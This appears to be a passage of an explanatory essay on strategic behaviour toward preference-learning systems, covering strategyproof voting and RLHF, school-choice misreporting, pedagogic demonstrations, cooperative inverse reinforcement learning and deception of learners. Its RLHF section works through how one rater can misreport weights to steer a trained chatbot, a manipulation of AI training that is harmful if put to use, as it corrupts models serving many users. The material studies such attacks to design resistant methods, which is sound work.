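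A better ballot would not solve the problem of the voter who likes A best but votes for B, because any deterministic rule that lets any of the three candidates win and gives no voter total control will sometimes give someone a reason to misreport their preferences.

Relaxing the theorem's conditions makes other rules possible. Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two candidates, as is choosing the median of the voters' favourites when preferences are single-peaked. A designer can also use chance, drawing one ballot at random and electing that voter's favourite. The voter has no reason to abandon A, because their ballot counts only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the winner. This rule, called random dictatorship, would reveal whether the voter likes A best, which ordinary ballots cast under the same polls could not. However, it may elect a candidate whom almost everyone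 except the drawn voter dislikes.

In 1978 Gibbard showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and "duples", which are rules that only choose between two fixed options.

### How one rater can steer a chatbot

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with several raters, a developer can fit a separate reward function to each person's comparisons of answers, then train the system to give answers with the highest average reward. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues study what would happen if raters chose their comparisons to steer the result. They assume that raters follow the noisily rational model and that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer.

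One of their examples has two features, which we can call brevity and politeness. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on each. A curt answer scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on politeness. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about politeness, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, the balanced answer has a total reward of 1 and the curt one 0.75, so the system learns to give balanced answers.

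The first rater can instead make comparisons as if they disliked politeness as much as they like brevity. The balanced answer then appears worth nothing to that rater, so its total falls to 0.5 and the curt answer wins. The first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. Some developers maximise the reward of the worst-off rater instead of the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same false report also succeeds under that method when the other rater gives equal weight to both features.

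A single rater can do much more damage. Suppose ten raters each give a weight of 1 to accuracy, and an eleventh gives a weight of 1 to flattery. An accurate answer scores 0.98 on accuracy. A rambling answer scores 0.1 on flattery and 0.99 on mentions of the weather, which nobody cares about. The accurate answer is worth 9.8 in total and the rambling one 0.1. But if the eleventh rater pretends to care only about the weather, with a weight of 10, the rambling answer appears to be worth 9.9 and wins.

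Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this form to show that one rater can reduce total welfare from almost the maximum to almost zero. The rater can easily fake a strong preference by always choosing the answer that mentions the weather, because perfect consistency implies a strong preference under the noisily rational model. But the attack needs a reported weight ten times anyone else's, so a developer could prevent this version by putting every rater's weights on the same scale.

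### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that protecting against manipulation can greatly reduce total welfare. With k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve only about 1/k of the highest possible total, so ten raters might get a tenth of what was available.

The proof turns any election into an RLHF problem, using a prompt with one possible answer for each candidate. Each answer has its own feature, so raters can rank the answers in any order. Each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost 0. We could then use a strategyproof training method as a strategyproof voting rule, by giving it the voters' rankings in this form and electing the candidate whose answer it picks. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the method must either follow a dictator or have at most two answers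 it can ever pick.

Either way, the method does badly in some cases. If it has a dictator, suppose the dictator likes answer 1 best and answer 2 almost as much, while everyone else likes answer 2 best and answer 1 least. The method picks answer 1, which is worth about 1 in total, although answer 2 is worth about k. If the method can only pick one of two fixed answers, suppose all the raters agree on two other answers as their first and second choices. They get almost nothing when they could have had a total value of k.

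Using chance doesn't improve the guarantee. Suppose every rater has a different favourite but the same second choice. A dictator drawn at random picks their own favourite, worth about 1 in total, rather than the compromise, worth almost k. A duple can pick the compromise only if it is one of the duple's two answers, which is rare when there are enough possible answers.

This is a limit on what a method can guarantee, and it depends on the raters disagreeing severely. If they largely agree, even a dictator will choose something most of them like.

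### The pessimistic median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption about what the system can do. Their method applies the median to the raters' weights:

1. For each rater, find the weights that make their comparisons most likely.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights behind the rater's comparisons.
3. Take one set of weights from each region and find the median weight on each feature separately. Do this for every possible combination, which gives a set of candidate medians.
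4. Score each policy, or way of answering prompts, by the lowest average reward it would earn under any of the candidates.
5. Adopt the policy with the highest score.

The method is pessimistic because it scores policies by their lowest reward, which counts against those whose value depends on poorly estimated weights.

The added assumption is that the system can adjust each feature independently between fixed limits. If three raters give jokes weights of 2, 0.5 and −1, the median is 0.5, so the best policy includes as many jokes as the limit allows. The rater who dislikes jokes can report −100 without changing the median. In effect, the raters vote separately on whether to have more or less of each feature, with the majority deciding, and nobody gains by voting against their own wishes.

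This reasoning fails if more of one feature means less of another. Suppose the system can only give the balanced or the curt answer from before, and three raters have the weights below.

| | Weight on brevity | Weight on politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| **Median** | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With the median weights, the balanced answer wins by 0.55 to 0.525. Rater 1 slightly prefers the curt answer, which they value at 0.75, compared with 0.7 for the balanced one. If they report a weight of −1 on politeness, the median weight on politeness falls to 0 and the curt answer wins. Real answers involve many such conflicts, for instance between being thorough and being short, so this assumption is a serious restriction.

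Even when it holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Estimation errors can make a slightly positive median look negative, so a rater may occasionally gain by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, apart from a logarithmic term, the gain is at most proportional to

κ · √(d ÷ n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons provide little information about some of the policies the system might adopt. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit.

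If everyone is honest, average welfare falls short of the best possible by roughly order √(d ÷ k) + k · √(d ÷ n), again adjusting for how informative the comparisons are. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second unless each rater also makes many more comparisons.

The first term relies on the median being close to the average in a large group. This assumption is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority feels strongly. Suppose six out of ten raters give jokes a weight of 0.1 and the other four give them −1. The median is positive but the average is −0.34, so the method would fill the chatbot's answers with jokes that do more harm than good. Recruiting more raters with the same mix of opinions would not help.

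### Menus, votes and payments

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features. They ask which rules are strategyproof when people report those weights directly, leaving aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy comparisons.

They show that every such rule amounts to offering each person a menu of possible model behaviours, determined by other people's reports, and giving them their favourite item on it. The median works this way. If four raters report formality levels of 2, 4, 5 and 6, the fifth can get any level between 4 and 5, so someone who honestly reports 10 gets 5. Under averaging, the fifth rater could get anything from 3.4 to 7.4, but an honest report of 10 produces 5.4 rather than 7.4.

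Under one group of strategyproof rules, people vote separately on each choice the model will face. For every pair of answers, the rule counts how many people would choose each one and adopts the majority's choice. Each vote has only two options, and exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect. But this also lets a majority who barely care repeatedly overrule a minority who care a great deal.

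Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a single trained model can give everyone the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship, so the developer doesn't have to let one randomly chosen person decide everything. But because people would be no better off on average, they could still miss out on a compromise they all like.

Payments make it possible to choose the option with the highest total welfare without rewarding exaggeration. The usual approach charges people for the loss their reports cause others. In the example with two raters, suppose a reward of 1 is worth a dollar to each. The rater who feigns a dislike of politeness gains 25 cents but costs the other rater 50 cents. They must pay that 50 cents, so they would have done better to be honest.

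Payments require a common measure of reward and money, and they give more influence to people who can easily afford to pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider them impractical in many real applications. Hao and Duan add that existing payment schemes for language models mostly cover single rounds of feedback, whereas people who give feedback repeatedly can misreport now to gain influence later.

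Some designers train neural networks to find good payment rules. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, explain that the usual training method searches for profitable lies and penalises the network for any that the search finds. If the search is weak, the rule can look strategyproof during training and then fail when someone finds a better lie.

Hao and Duan propose to reward accuracy with influence instead of money. In their setting, a navigation service asks workers whether a road is congested, and road sensors later show who was right. The service gives more weight to workers who have been accurate, so those who want influence do best by reporting what they believe. Over time the service learns to rely on the most accurate worker, which it would never do by taking the median of the reports. But the method needs questions whose answers someone can check, which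 rules out asking a rater which of two poems they prefer.

### Deferred acceptance

School admissions provide some of the best evidence on whether people are honest when honesty pays. Many education systems use a procedure called deferred acceptance:

1. Each student applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
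2. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists. Each school compares the new applicants with those it has kept, again keeps the ones with the highest priority, and rejects the others.
3. This continues until no rejected student has another school to apply to. Only then do the places become final.

Unlike Cambridge's immediate acceptance, this procedure has the second school on a list consider the child on equal terms with those who listed it first. Listing a competitive school first therefore doesn't hurt a child's chances at the next one, and no applicant can do better than to list schools in their true order of preference. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because the theorem assumes that people may rank the possible outcomes in any order, whereas each applicant here cares only about their own place.

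In their survey of school assignment, Che and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only if applicants can list every school at no cost. Suppose a student prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, but may list only three schools. If the student has little chance at b and may need d as a fallback, listing a, c and d makes sense.

Kamada, Kojima and Matsushita (2025), in *The Walras-Bowley Lecture*, study Japanese daycare systems that limit families to five or ten choices. The best-fitting of the sixteen models they compared assumed that families are optimistic about their chances but still leave out daycares they think they cannot get into. These families are responding sensibly to a rule that isn't strategyproof.

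Deferred acceptance also rewards honesty only with respect to the child's own place. If a district used the lists to decide which schools to close, a family that preferred another school might still list its local one first to keep it open. Anyone designing a learner to get honest reports therefore has to consider every way the learner will use them.

### Misreporting when honesty is best

Many applicants misreport even under deferred acceptance. The best-known figures are similar, but they measure different things.

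| Applicants | Limit on the list | Evidence of misreporting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates in Israel | None | Preferred an unfunded place to a funded one on the same programme, or left out the funded one | 19% of lists where this could show |
| Medical students in the US | 700 programmes | Said their list was not their true order | 17% |
| School applicants in Mexico City | 20 options | Wanted an elite school most but did not list one first | 20% |

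The Israeli case is the clearest because it doesn't rely on what applicants say about themselves. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, examined 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place on a programme that also offered funded ones. The funding came with no conditions, and the organisers kept the lists secret and repeatedly told applicants that misreporting could only hurt them. Even so, 137 of these lists, about 7 per cent of all lists submitted, ranked the unfunded place higher or omitted the funded one. The test could not detect other kinds of misreporting.

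The American figure needs more caution. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 students between the deadline for submitting lists and the results. Only 5 per cent said they had departed from their true order for strategic reasons. Most of the others who departed from it cited reasons such as family or location, and may have understood "preferences" to mean their view of a programme's professional merits. Long lists cost extra, but the limit of 700 programmes was irrelevant in practice because students normally rank only the programmes that interviewed them, typically about 11.

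However, surveys can miss people who misreport. When Hassidim and colleagues telephoned applicants, they reached 53 who had ranked or omitted funded places in this way, and only 29 admitted it. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek avoided self-reports by giving 1,714 medical students a similar matching task with real incentives, just after the actual match. In that task, 23 per cent misreported.

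Mexico City limits the length of lists, so its rule is not strictly strategyproof. Chen and Pereyra (2016), in *Self-Selection in School Choice*, used a survey to identify students whose favourite school was one of a group of elite schools run by the national university. A fifth of them put some other school first. Che and colleagues report that fewer than 3 per cent of these students listed the full 20 options, so the limit can't explain much of this. Filling in a long list may still take effort.

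Che and colleagues describe similar behaviour in other systems with limits. In Chile, 90 per cent of college applicants list fewer programmes than they are allowed, but only 43 per cent say they listed their true favourite first. In Denmark, where the limit is eight, 20 per cent of surveyed applicants said they would change their list if they could get in anywhere, though only 2 per cent had used all eight choices. Listing fewer programmes than allowed is therefore not good evidence that an applicant was honest.

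### Hopeless options, misunderstanding and disappointment

The simplest explanation is that people skip options they think are hopeless. If a student has no chance at a school, leaving it out doesn't change where they go. But students can misjudge their chances. In Mexico City, students submitted their lists in March, before taking the entrance exam in June. Chen and Pereyra found that about 23 per cent of those who had skipped the elite schools scored well enough to get into one. Students from poorer families were more likely to skip them, even when their earlier grades were the same. The official advice may have contributed by telling students to be "very conscious and objective about your likely performance" when choosing.

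Other applicants misunderstand the rule. After the 2014 match in Israel, 18 per cent of surveyed applicants said there was an advantage in ranking programmes that were more likely to take them, although the question included a reminder that there wasn't. Weaker applicants seem especially prone to misreporting. Those no programme would accept were twice as likely to misrank or omit a funded place. Hassidim and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which players received a signal of their priority before ranking prizes. They estimate that the same person was about three times as likely to misreport after the worst signal as after the best.

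Some people may leave out a school to avoid disappointment, even though they understand the rule. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, model applicants who compare their result with what they had expected and feel losses more strongly than gains. If p is the chance of getting into an elite school instead of the local one, and D is how much better the elite school is, then listing it first adds p · D to the expected value of the result. It also creates an expected cost of

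Λ · p · (1 − p) · D,

where Λ measures how much more losses matter than gains. Suppose Λ = 2 and D = 4. With a 10 per cent chance of a place, the benefit is 0.4 and the cost is 0.72, so the student leaves the elite school out. With a 60 per cent chance, the benefit is 2.4 and the cost 1.92, so the student lists it.

Misunderstanding and fear of disappointment both predict more misreporting among applicants with poor chances, so we can't tell from that pattern which is at work. Meisner and von Wangenheim think both are. They note that advice and training help some participants, which suggests confusion, while others still misreport after practice and when the stakes are high. Better explanations should help applicants who are confused, but the rule isn't strategyproof for those who want to avoid disappointment, because they have a reason to misreport that its designers didn't allow for.

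### Learning from lists that contain mistakes

Most of these misreports do the applicant little harm. Meisner and von Wangenheim cite estimates that only 2 to 8 per cent of the obvious misreports in Israel left the applicant worse off. Even harmless misreports can mislead a learner, because a choice that makes no difference to the applicant may look like evidence of a strong dislike.

*Leveraging Uncertainties to Infer Preferences* (Che, Hahm and He, 2024) gives an example in which a student prefers school b to school a, and school a to school c. One lottery number decides admission to all three schools, and school a requires the best number, followed by b and then c. Any number good enough for school a is also good enough for b, which the student likes better, so the student loses nothing by listing only b and c. A learner that assumes the student likes unlisted schools least will then wrongly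 infer that the student prefers c to a.

The three economists trust only the choices that affect where a student is assigned. They simulate the lottery many times, and for each draw they assume that the assigned school is the student's favourite among those that would have admitted them. They then combine these comparisons, leaving out unlikely draws that applicants may not have thought about. In the example, this shows that b ranks above both a and c, but leaves the order of a and c open.

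They applied the method to high school admissions on Staten Island, New York, to predict what would happen if schools stopped giving priority by grades or location. Such a reform aims partly to narrow the gap between racial groups in the share of Black or Hispanic students at the schools they attend. The new method predicted twice as large a reduction in this gap as taking the lists at face value, though both predicted modest effects.

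A district that wanted to know how the student ranks schools a and c could change the lottery. If each school drew its own numbers, the student might sometimes qualify for a and c but not b. They could then lose a place they wanted by leaving school a off the list, which would give them a reason to include it.

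## The view that people will choose in ways that teach the learner

Strategyproof rules protect a learner from people who would gain by misleading it. But someone showing a household robot how to load a dishwasher wants it to learn correctly, and so has a reason to make their preferences easier to infer. Supporters of this view hold that strategic choices help inference when the person and the learner want the same outcome. The person's choices can then reveal more than sincere ones would, especially if the learner expects the person to be teaching.

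### Choosing a path that is easy to read

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, modelled the difference between doing a task and showing someone how to do it. They start with an ordinary Bayesian observer, who sees a noisily rational person take a path j, assumes that they are simply doing the task, and infers the reward function R:

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) · P(R),

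where P(R) is how likely the observer thought R was beforehand. A teacher knows R, works through the same calculation, and favours paths that will lead the observer to the right answer:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α.

The higher α is, the more reliably the teacher picks the most informative path. Similarly, someone explaining even numbers would do better to give 2, 18 and 202 as examples than 2, 2 and 2. Both sets contain only even numbers, but the second suggests that "even" means "two".

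A small grid, two tiles high and three wide, shows why a teacher might take a longer path. A person walks from the bottom left corner to a goal in the bottom right, which is worth 10 points, and each step costs 1 point. The top middle tile is orange, and the observer thinks orange is equally likely to be safe or to cost 2 points. The efficient path runs along the bottom row and is worth 8 points. Going up and across the orange tile takes four steps, so it is worth 6 points if orange is safe and 4 if it is dangerous.

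The table compares someone doing the task, with β = 1, and someone showing it, with α = 5. The last two columns give the beliefs of an observer who knows whether the person is doing the task or showing it.

| | Takes longer path if orange is safe | Takes longer path if orange is dangerous | Belief that orange is safe after longer path | Belief that orange is safe after efficient path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
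| Doing | 12% | 2% | 87% | 47% |
| Showing | 95% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 4% |

The efficient path is better whether or not orange is safe, so the learner can infer almost nothing from it when the person is only doing the task. If the person is teaching, the same path is strong evidence that orange is dangerous, because a teacher would almost certainly have crossed the orange tile if it were safe.

The formula for showing ignores what the longer path costs the teacher. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, corrected this by having the teacher maximise

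points + κ · (rise in the observer's belief in the truth),

where κ measures how much the teacher cares about being understood. In the grid, the longer path costs 2 points and leaves an observer who isn't expecting teaching 40 percentage points surer of the truth. It is therefore worth taking if κ is above about 5.

### Experiments on showing and doing

In a 2016 paper, Ho and colleagues tested the model on 60 people recruited online. Each person moved around a grid with three possible goals and knew which one held the reward. One group earned a bonus for reaching that goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

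Arriving at a goal reveals it, but some routes make it clearer. Someone heading for the upper of two goals on the right can go up first, or go right first and seem for a while to be heading for the lower one. For two of the goals, people who were showing their goal took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. The showing group also swerved more on the way to the remaining goal, which the model had not predicted.

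In the other experiment, 60 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, and everyone did the task once for each of the eight combinations. People in the showing group knew that a partner would watch them and then use what they had learned on a different grid, and that they would earn the partner's points as well as their own. They wandered across several safe colours and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group.

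The two groups won about the same number of points on their own grids. Detours over safe tiles lost no points, so the experiment shows little about how much people would give up to teach. But it does show that a learner can benefit from teaching without expecting it. The researchers gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task, and it recovered the rewards more accurately from the paths of people who were showing.

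### A game in which only the person knows the goal

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe teaching as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone making either a separate goal. The setup also keeps the robot from adopting the human's desires as its own, since a robot that learns its owner wants coffee should fetch the coffee rather than want to drink it.

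An example from the paper shows why acting as an ordinary expert is not always the best way to teach. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ could be anything from 0 to 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that θ was below one half, probably well below, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1 over the 90 staples.

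Making two staples leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. Comparing these totals, and doing the same for paperclips, shows that the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that assumed the human was acting as an expert would therefore wrongly conclude that this human valued the two items equally, though it would still make the right things. To infer the preference correctly as well, it would have to assume the human was teaching.

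The researchers also simulated a human steering a robot around a map before the robot took over from a random starting point. An expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else, while a teacher also visits other good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after a teacher's demonstration than after an expert's. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be somewhat unreliable. If it expected perfection, too many reward functions led to the same path, and the human couldn't show it which was right.

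Finding the best pair of strategies is harder. It takes a great deal of computation and assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a plan before the human learns the goal. The paper acknowledges that nobody can program people to follow such a plan.

### What researchers have built on the game

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) combined the game with cognitive scientists' models of how people teach, so that the robot would interpret a human's actions as teaching. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) extended the idea to language. A forager teaching a beginner about mushrooms can give an instruction, such as "pick that one", or a description, such as "the spotted ones are poisonous". In the paper's model, instructions are better when the listener has few decisions left to make, and descriptions when there are many. A listener who understands this can infer what the speaker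 values from how they phrased it.

Most early work used only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used a building task in the game Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant couldn't see the building plan, but it completed about 27 per cent of the structure while helping a simulated person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for agreeing on a plan, in which a human and an assistant each adjust their behaviour over repeated rounds until their joint strategy is nearly the best possible.

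### When the learner is wrong about teaching

A learner that expects teaching can badly misread someone who is just doing the task. In the grid with the orange tile, such a person takes the efficient path, which avoids orange, 88 per cent of the time even when orange is safe. A learner that took this person for a teacher would become 96 per cent sure that orange was dangerous. The opposite mistake is milder. If orange is dangerous and a teacher avoids it, a learner that isn't expecting teaching stays close to even odds when it could have been nearly certain.

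Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether the mistake of expecting teaching is always the more costly one. They call a learner literal if it assumes that the person is not teaching. They proved that, whatever the task, the four possible pairings rank as follows, with ties allowed:

1. The person teaches and the learner expects it.
2. The person teaches and the learner is literal.
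3. The person just acts and the learner is literal.
4. The person just acts and the learner expects teaching.

The proof compares neighbouring pairs. When the person teaches, a learner that expects teaching does at least as well as any other, because its strategy is the best reply to a teacher. With a literal learner, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who just acts, since teaching is meant to improve on just acting. When the person just acts, the literal learner's strategy is the best reply. The result assumes that the person and the learner want the same thing. It doesn't establish how large the gaps in performance are, so expecting teaching could still be the better choice if enough people teach.

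Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on the paths that people had taken across the coloured tiles. As the proof predicts, the literal learner did better with people who were trying to teach than the other learner did with people who were just doing the task. More surprisingly, the literal learner was also slightly more accurate when both watched people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant.

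Part of the explanation is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so as the model predicts. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of people in the showing group, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 90 per cent of the doing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent were teachers, the accuracy of the learner based on the teaching model fell by about ten points, to 90 per cent. That was still higher than the literal learner's accuracy, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

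### Predicting people better and understanding them worse

Giving the learner a better model of how people teach does not necessarily improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and teaching models, which predicted people's paths much better than either did alone, but the learner's inferences did not improve. They also proved that a model that predicts people's behavior more accurately can lead the learner to worse inferences.

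We can put their numbers into a story about nine people crossing different parks, each of whom knows whether the grass is open.

| | Crosses the grass | Takes the short pavement | Takes the long pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass open (3 people) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass closed (6 people) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model predicts these proportions exactly. Another wrongly predicts that four of the six people in closed parks will take the short pavement and two will take the long one. Both are used with the false assumption that half the parks are open. When someone takes the short pavement, the accurate model gives even odds that the grass is open. The inaccurate model gives odds of two to one that it is closed, which is correct, since two of the three people who took the short pavement were in closed parks. The inaccurate model gives the better inference here because its error happens to cancel the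 error in the assumption.

A learner can also try to work out how each person teaches. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) found that a robot learned the reward more accurately when it considered several possible teaching strategies and inferred the strategy and the reward together. This is more encouraging than Milli and Dragan's result with the mixture, but the approach still depends on the person using a strategy close to one the robot considers.

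### How human observers manage

People may handle the problem better than these learners do. In their 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 recorded paths across the coloured tiles to new participants, who had to judge which colours were safe. They told only some observers that whoever made the path was trying to show them the answer. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the path came from someone who was trying to show the answer. Telling observers to expect teaching multiplied the odds by 1.14.

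In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) found no significant sign that this second benefit depended on whether the person had really been teaching. The observers therefore don't seem to have made the mistake that worried Milli and Dragan, although the effect is small enough to leave some doubt.

The computer observers in the 2020 paper showed the same general pattern, even though they were given the same recordings that had favoured Milli and Dragan's literal learner. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because Milli and Dragan counted an inference as correct only if it got all three colours right, while Ho and colleagues scored each colour separately. Whether a learner does better by expecting teaching may depend on details like this, so it is risky to build in that assumption without testing it on the people who will use the learner.

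### A reply based on control

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend learners that expect people to teach them. In their example, a human and a robot build with blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds one, and the robot adds the last. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot starts out 80 per cent sure that the human wants the tall shape.

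If the human puts a block at the side, a literal robot reasons that everyone who wants the wide shape would do this, and so would half of those who want the tall one. The probability that the human wants the wide shape rises from 20 to 33 per cent, so the robot still favours the tall one and puts the last block on top. If the human starts on top, the robot finishes at the side. It builds the tall shape in both cases, so a human who wants the wide one cannot get it.

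A robot that expects the human to teach it considers what else the human could have done. Someone who wants the tall shape can start by placing a block on top, which loses them nothing and makes the goal clear even to a literal robot. So when the human places a block at the side instead, the robot infers that they want the wide shape.

If 80 per cent of people do want the tall shape, the two robots build the right shape this often:

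| | Nobody is teaching | Everybody is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Robot that expects teaching | 60% | 100% |

The figures match Milli and Dragan's ranking. When nobody is teaching, half the people who want the tall shape start at the side, so the robot that expects teaching does worse than the literal robot. In this example, it does better once more than half of the people who want the tall shape are teaching.

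Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's main argument is that a robot that expects teaching gives people more control. Even if people don't usually teach, this robot responds more to what they do, so anyone who works out how it responds can get either shape. People in a minority can't correct the literal robot if it assigns their wishes a low probability. The argument is a good reason to accept some loss of average accuracy when mistakes are serious and people have time to learn how the robot behaves. It is weaker when a system infers preferences from people who don't know it is observing them.

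The two researchers prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and signalling takes no extra effort. The orange tile fails the second condition, because crossing it takes the teacher two extra steps.

### When the buyer and the seller want different things

Someone who can predict a learner's inferences can also mislead it. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulate a buyer and a seller who meet once. The buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, gaining its value minus the distance. The seller sees this choice, knows both distances, and sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then buys one, gaining its value minus the price. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

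The model adds one level of reasoning at a time. Leaving out the random noise in the buyer's choices, the levels work like this:

1. A naive buyer treats each choice separately, and walks to the apple only if it is worth more than its distance.
2. A trusting seller infers values from the naive buyer's walk. If the buyer goes 8 steps for an apple, the apple must be worth at least 8, so the seller charges just under 8 for the next one.
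3. A deceptive buyer chooses the first fruit partly to influence the price of the next.
4. A sceptical seller expects this deception and discounts choices that a deceptive buyer would make anyway.
5. A buyer who expects scepticism looks for whatever deception is still possible.

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. Walking to the orange gains the buyer 0.5. The trusting seller then charges about 9 for an orange, so the buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of about 1. If the buyer eats the apple first, they lose 0.5, but the seller thinks the apple could be worth anything from 1 to 10 and charges about 5 for each fruit. The buyer then pays about 5 for an orange worth 9.5, for a total gain of about 4.

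A sceptical seller knows that deceptive buyers will take such a close apple whichever fruit they prefer. It is therefore no longer deceived, but it learns nothing from the choice and keeps the two prices equal. It can learn more when buyers would have to go far out of their way to hide their preference. If the buyer passes a nearby orange to reach a distant apple, the seller can be even surer than a trusting seller that the buyer likes apples.

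Alon and colleagues found that, as a result, the most sophisticated buyer could deceive the seller only slightly, mostly when the fruits were about equally far away. Otherwise it had to keep acting like the deceptive buyer, because choosing the fruit it preferred would have led the seller to overprice that fruit. They suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in games like this one.

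These players only maximised their own rewards and were not programmed to deceive or distrust. Alon and colleagues attribute the deception to the combination of conflicting rewards and the ability to model another mind. A listener who skips songs to shape later recommendations, or a worker who hides how fast they can work, could use the same reasoning. How closely people follow the model is an open question. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average, and each further level requires much more computation.

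A learner can also be too sceptical. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* simulates over-cautious players who see trickery in a partner who is acting openly, and lose as a result. A learner that always suspected deception would make this mistake with people who were trying to teach it. Nor can it sort people into teachers and deceivers, because the same person may be both. For example, a customer using a shop's automated assistant wants it to know their size and taste, but not how much they would pay.

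## Do people act strategically toward systems that learn from them?

Someone teaching a robot to load a dishwasher and a buyer hiding a taste for apples both think about what the learner will infer. People who click, skip and rate things online may not think about this at all. If they don't, the learner needs to model only their strategy toward other people, such as rival applicants for a school place. If they do, the learner's design affects the choices it learns from.

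Most recommender systems, which pick the songs, videos or posts each user sees, assume that a user's reaction depends only on the item and not on the algorithm that picked it. This assumption is hard to test on a live platform. If users click more after a change to the algorithm, they may like the new items better, or they may be clicking to correct the algorithm.

### Skipping a comedy you would enjoy

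Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model a platform that recommends items, watches how a user responds and updates its beliefs about the user by Bayes' rule. A naive user gives whatever response brings the most enjoyment now. A strategic user also counts the recommendations that the response will lead to. In a version with T recommendations, the strategic user maximises the expected value of

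U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T),

where Z is a recommendation, B is the response to it and U is the user's enjoyment. The naive user maximises each term separately and ignores the effect of today's response on tomorrow's recommendations. When T is 1 there is no tomorrow, so the two behave alike.

In the paper's main example, a platform offers horror films and comedies, and its algorithm recognises only three types of user: those who click on horror, those who click on comedy, and those who click on anything. Suppose there are ten films of each kind, and a user would enjoy eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. If the user clicks on even one comedy, the algorithm rules out the horror type.

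| | Naive user | Strategic user |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on | All ten films they enjoy | Only the eight horror films |
| Type the platform infers | Clicks on anything | Clicks only on horror |
| Resulting feed | Half horror, half comedy | Almost all horror |
| Clicks per 100 recommendations | 50 | About 80 |

The strategic user gives up two comedies and gets a much better feed. The platform gains too, because it earns money from clicks. Cen and colleagues prove that in this example the platform never does worse with a strategic user, as long as it keeps the same algorithm. The user's strategy makes up for how crude the platform's three types are.

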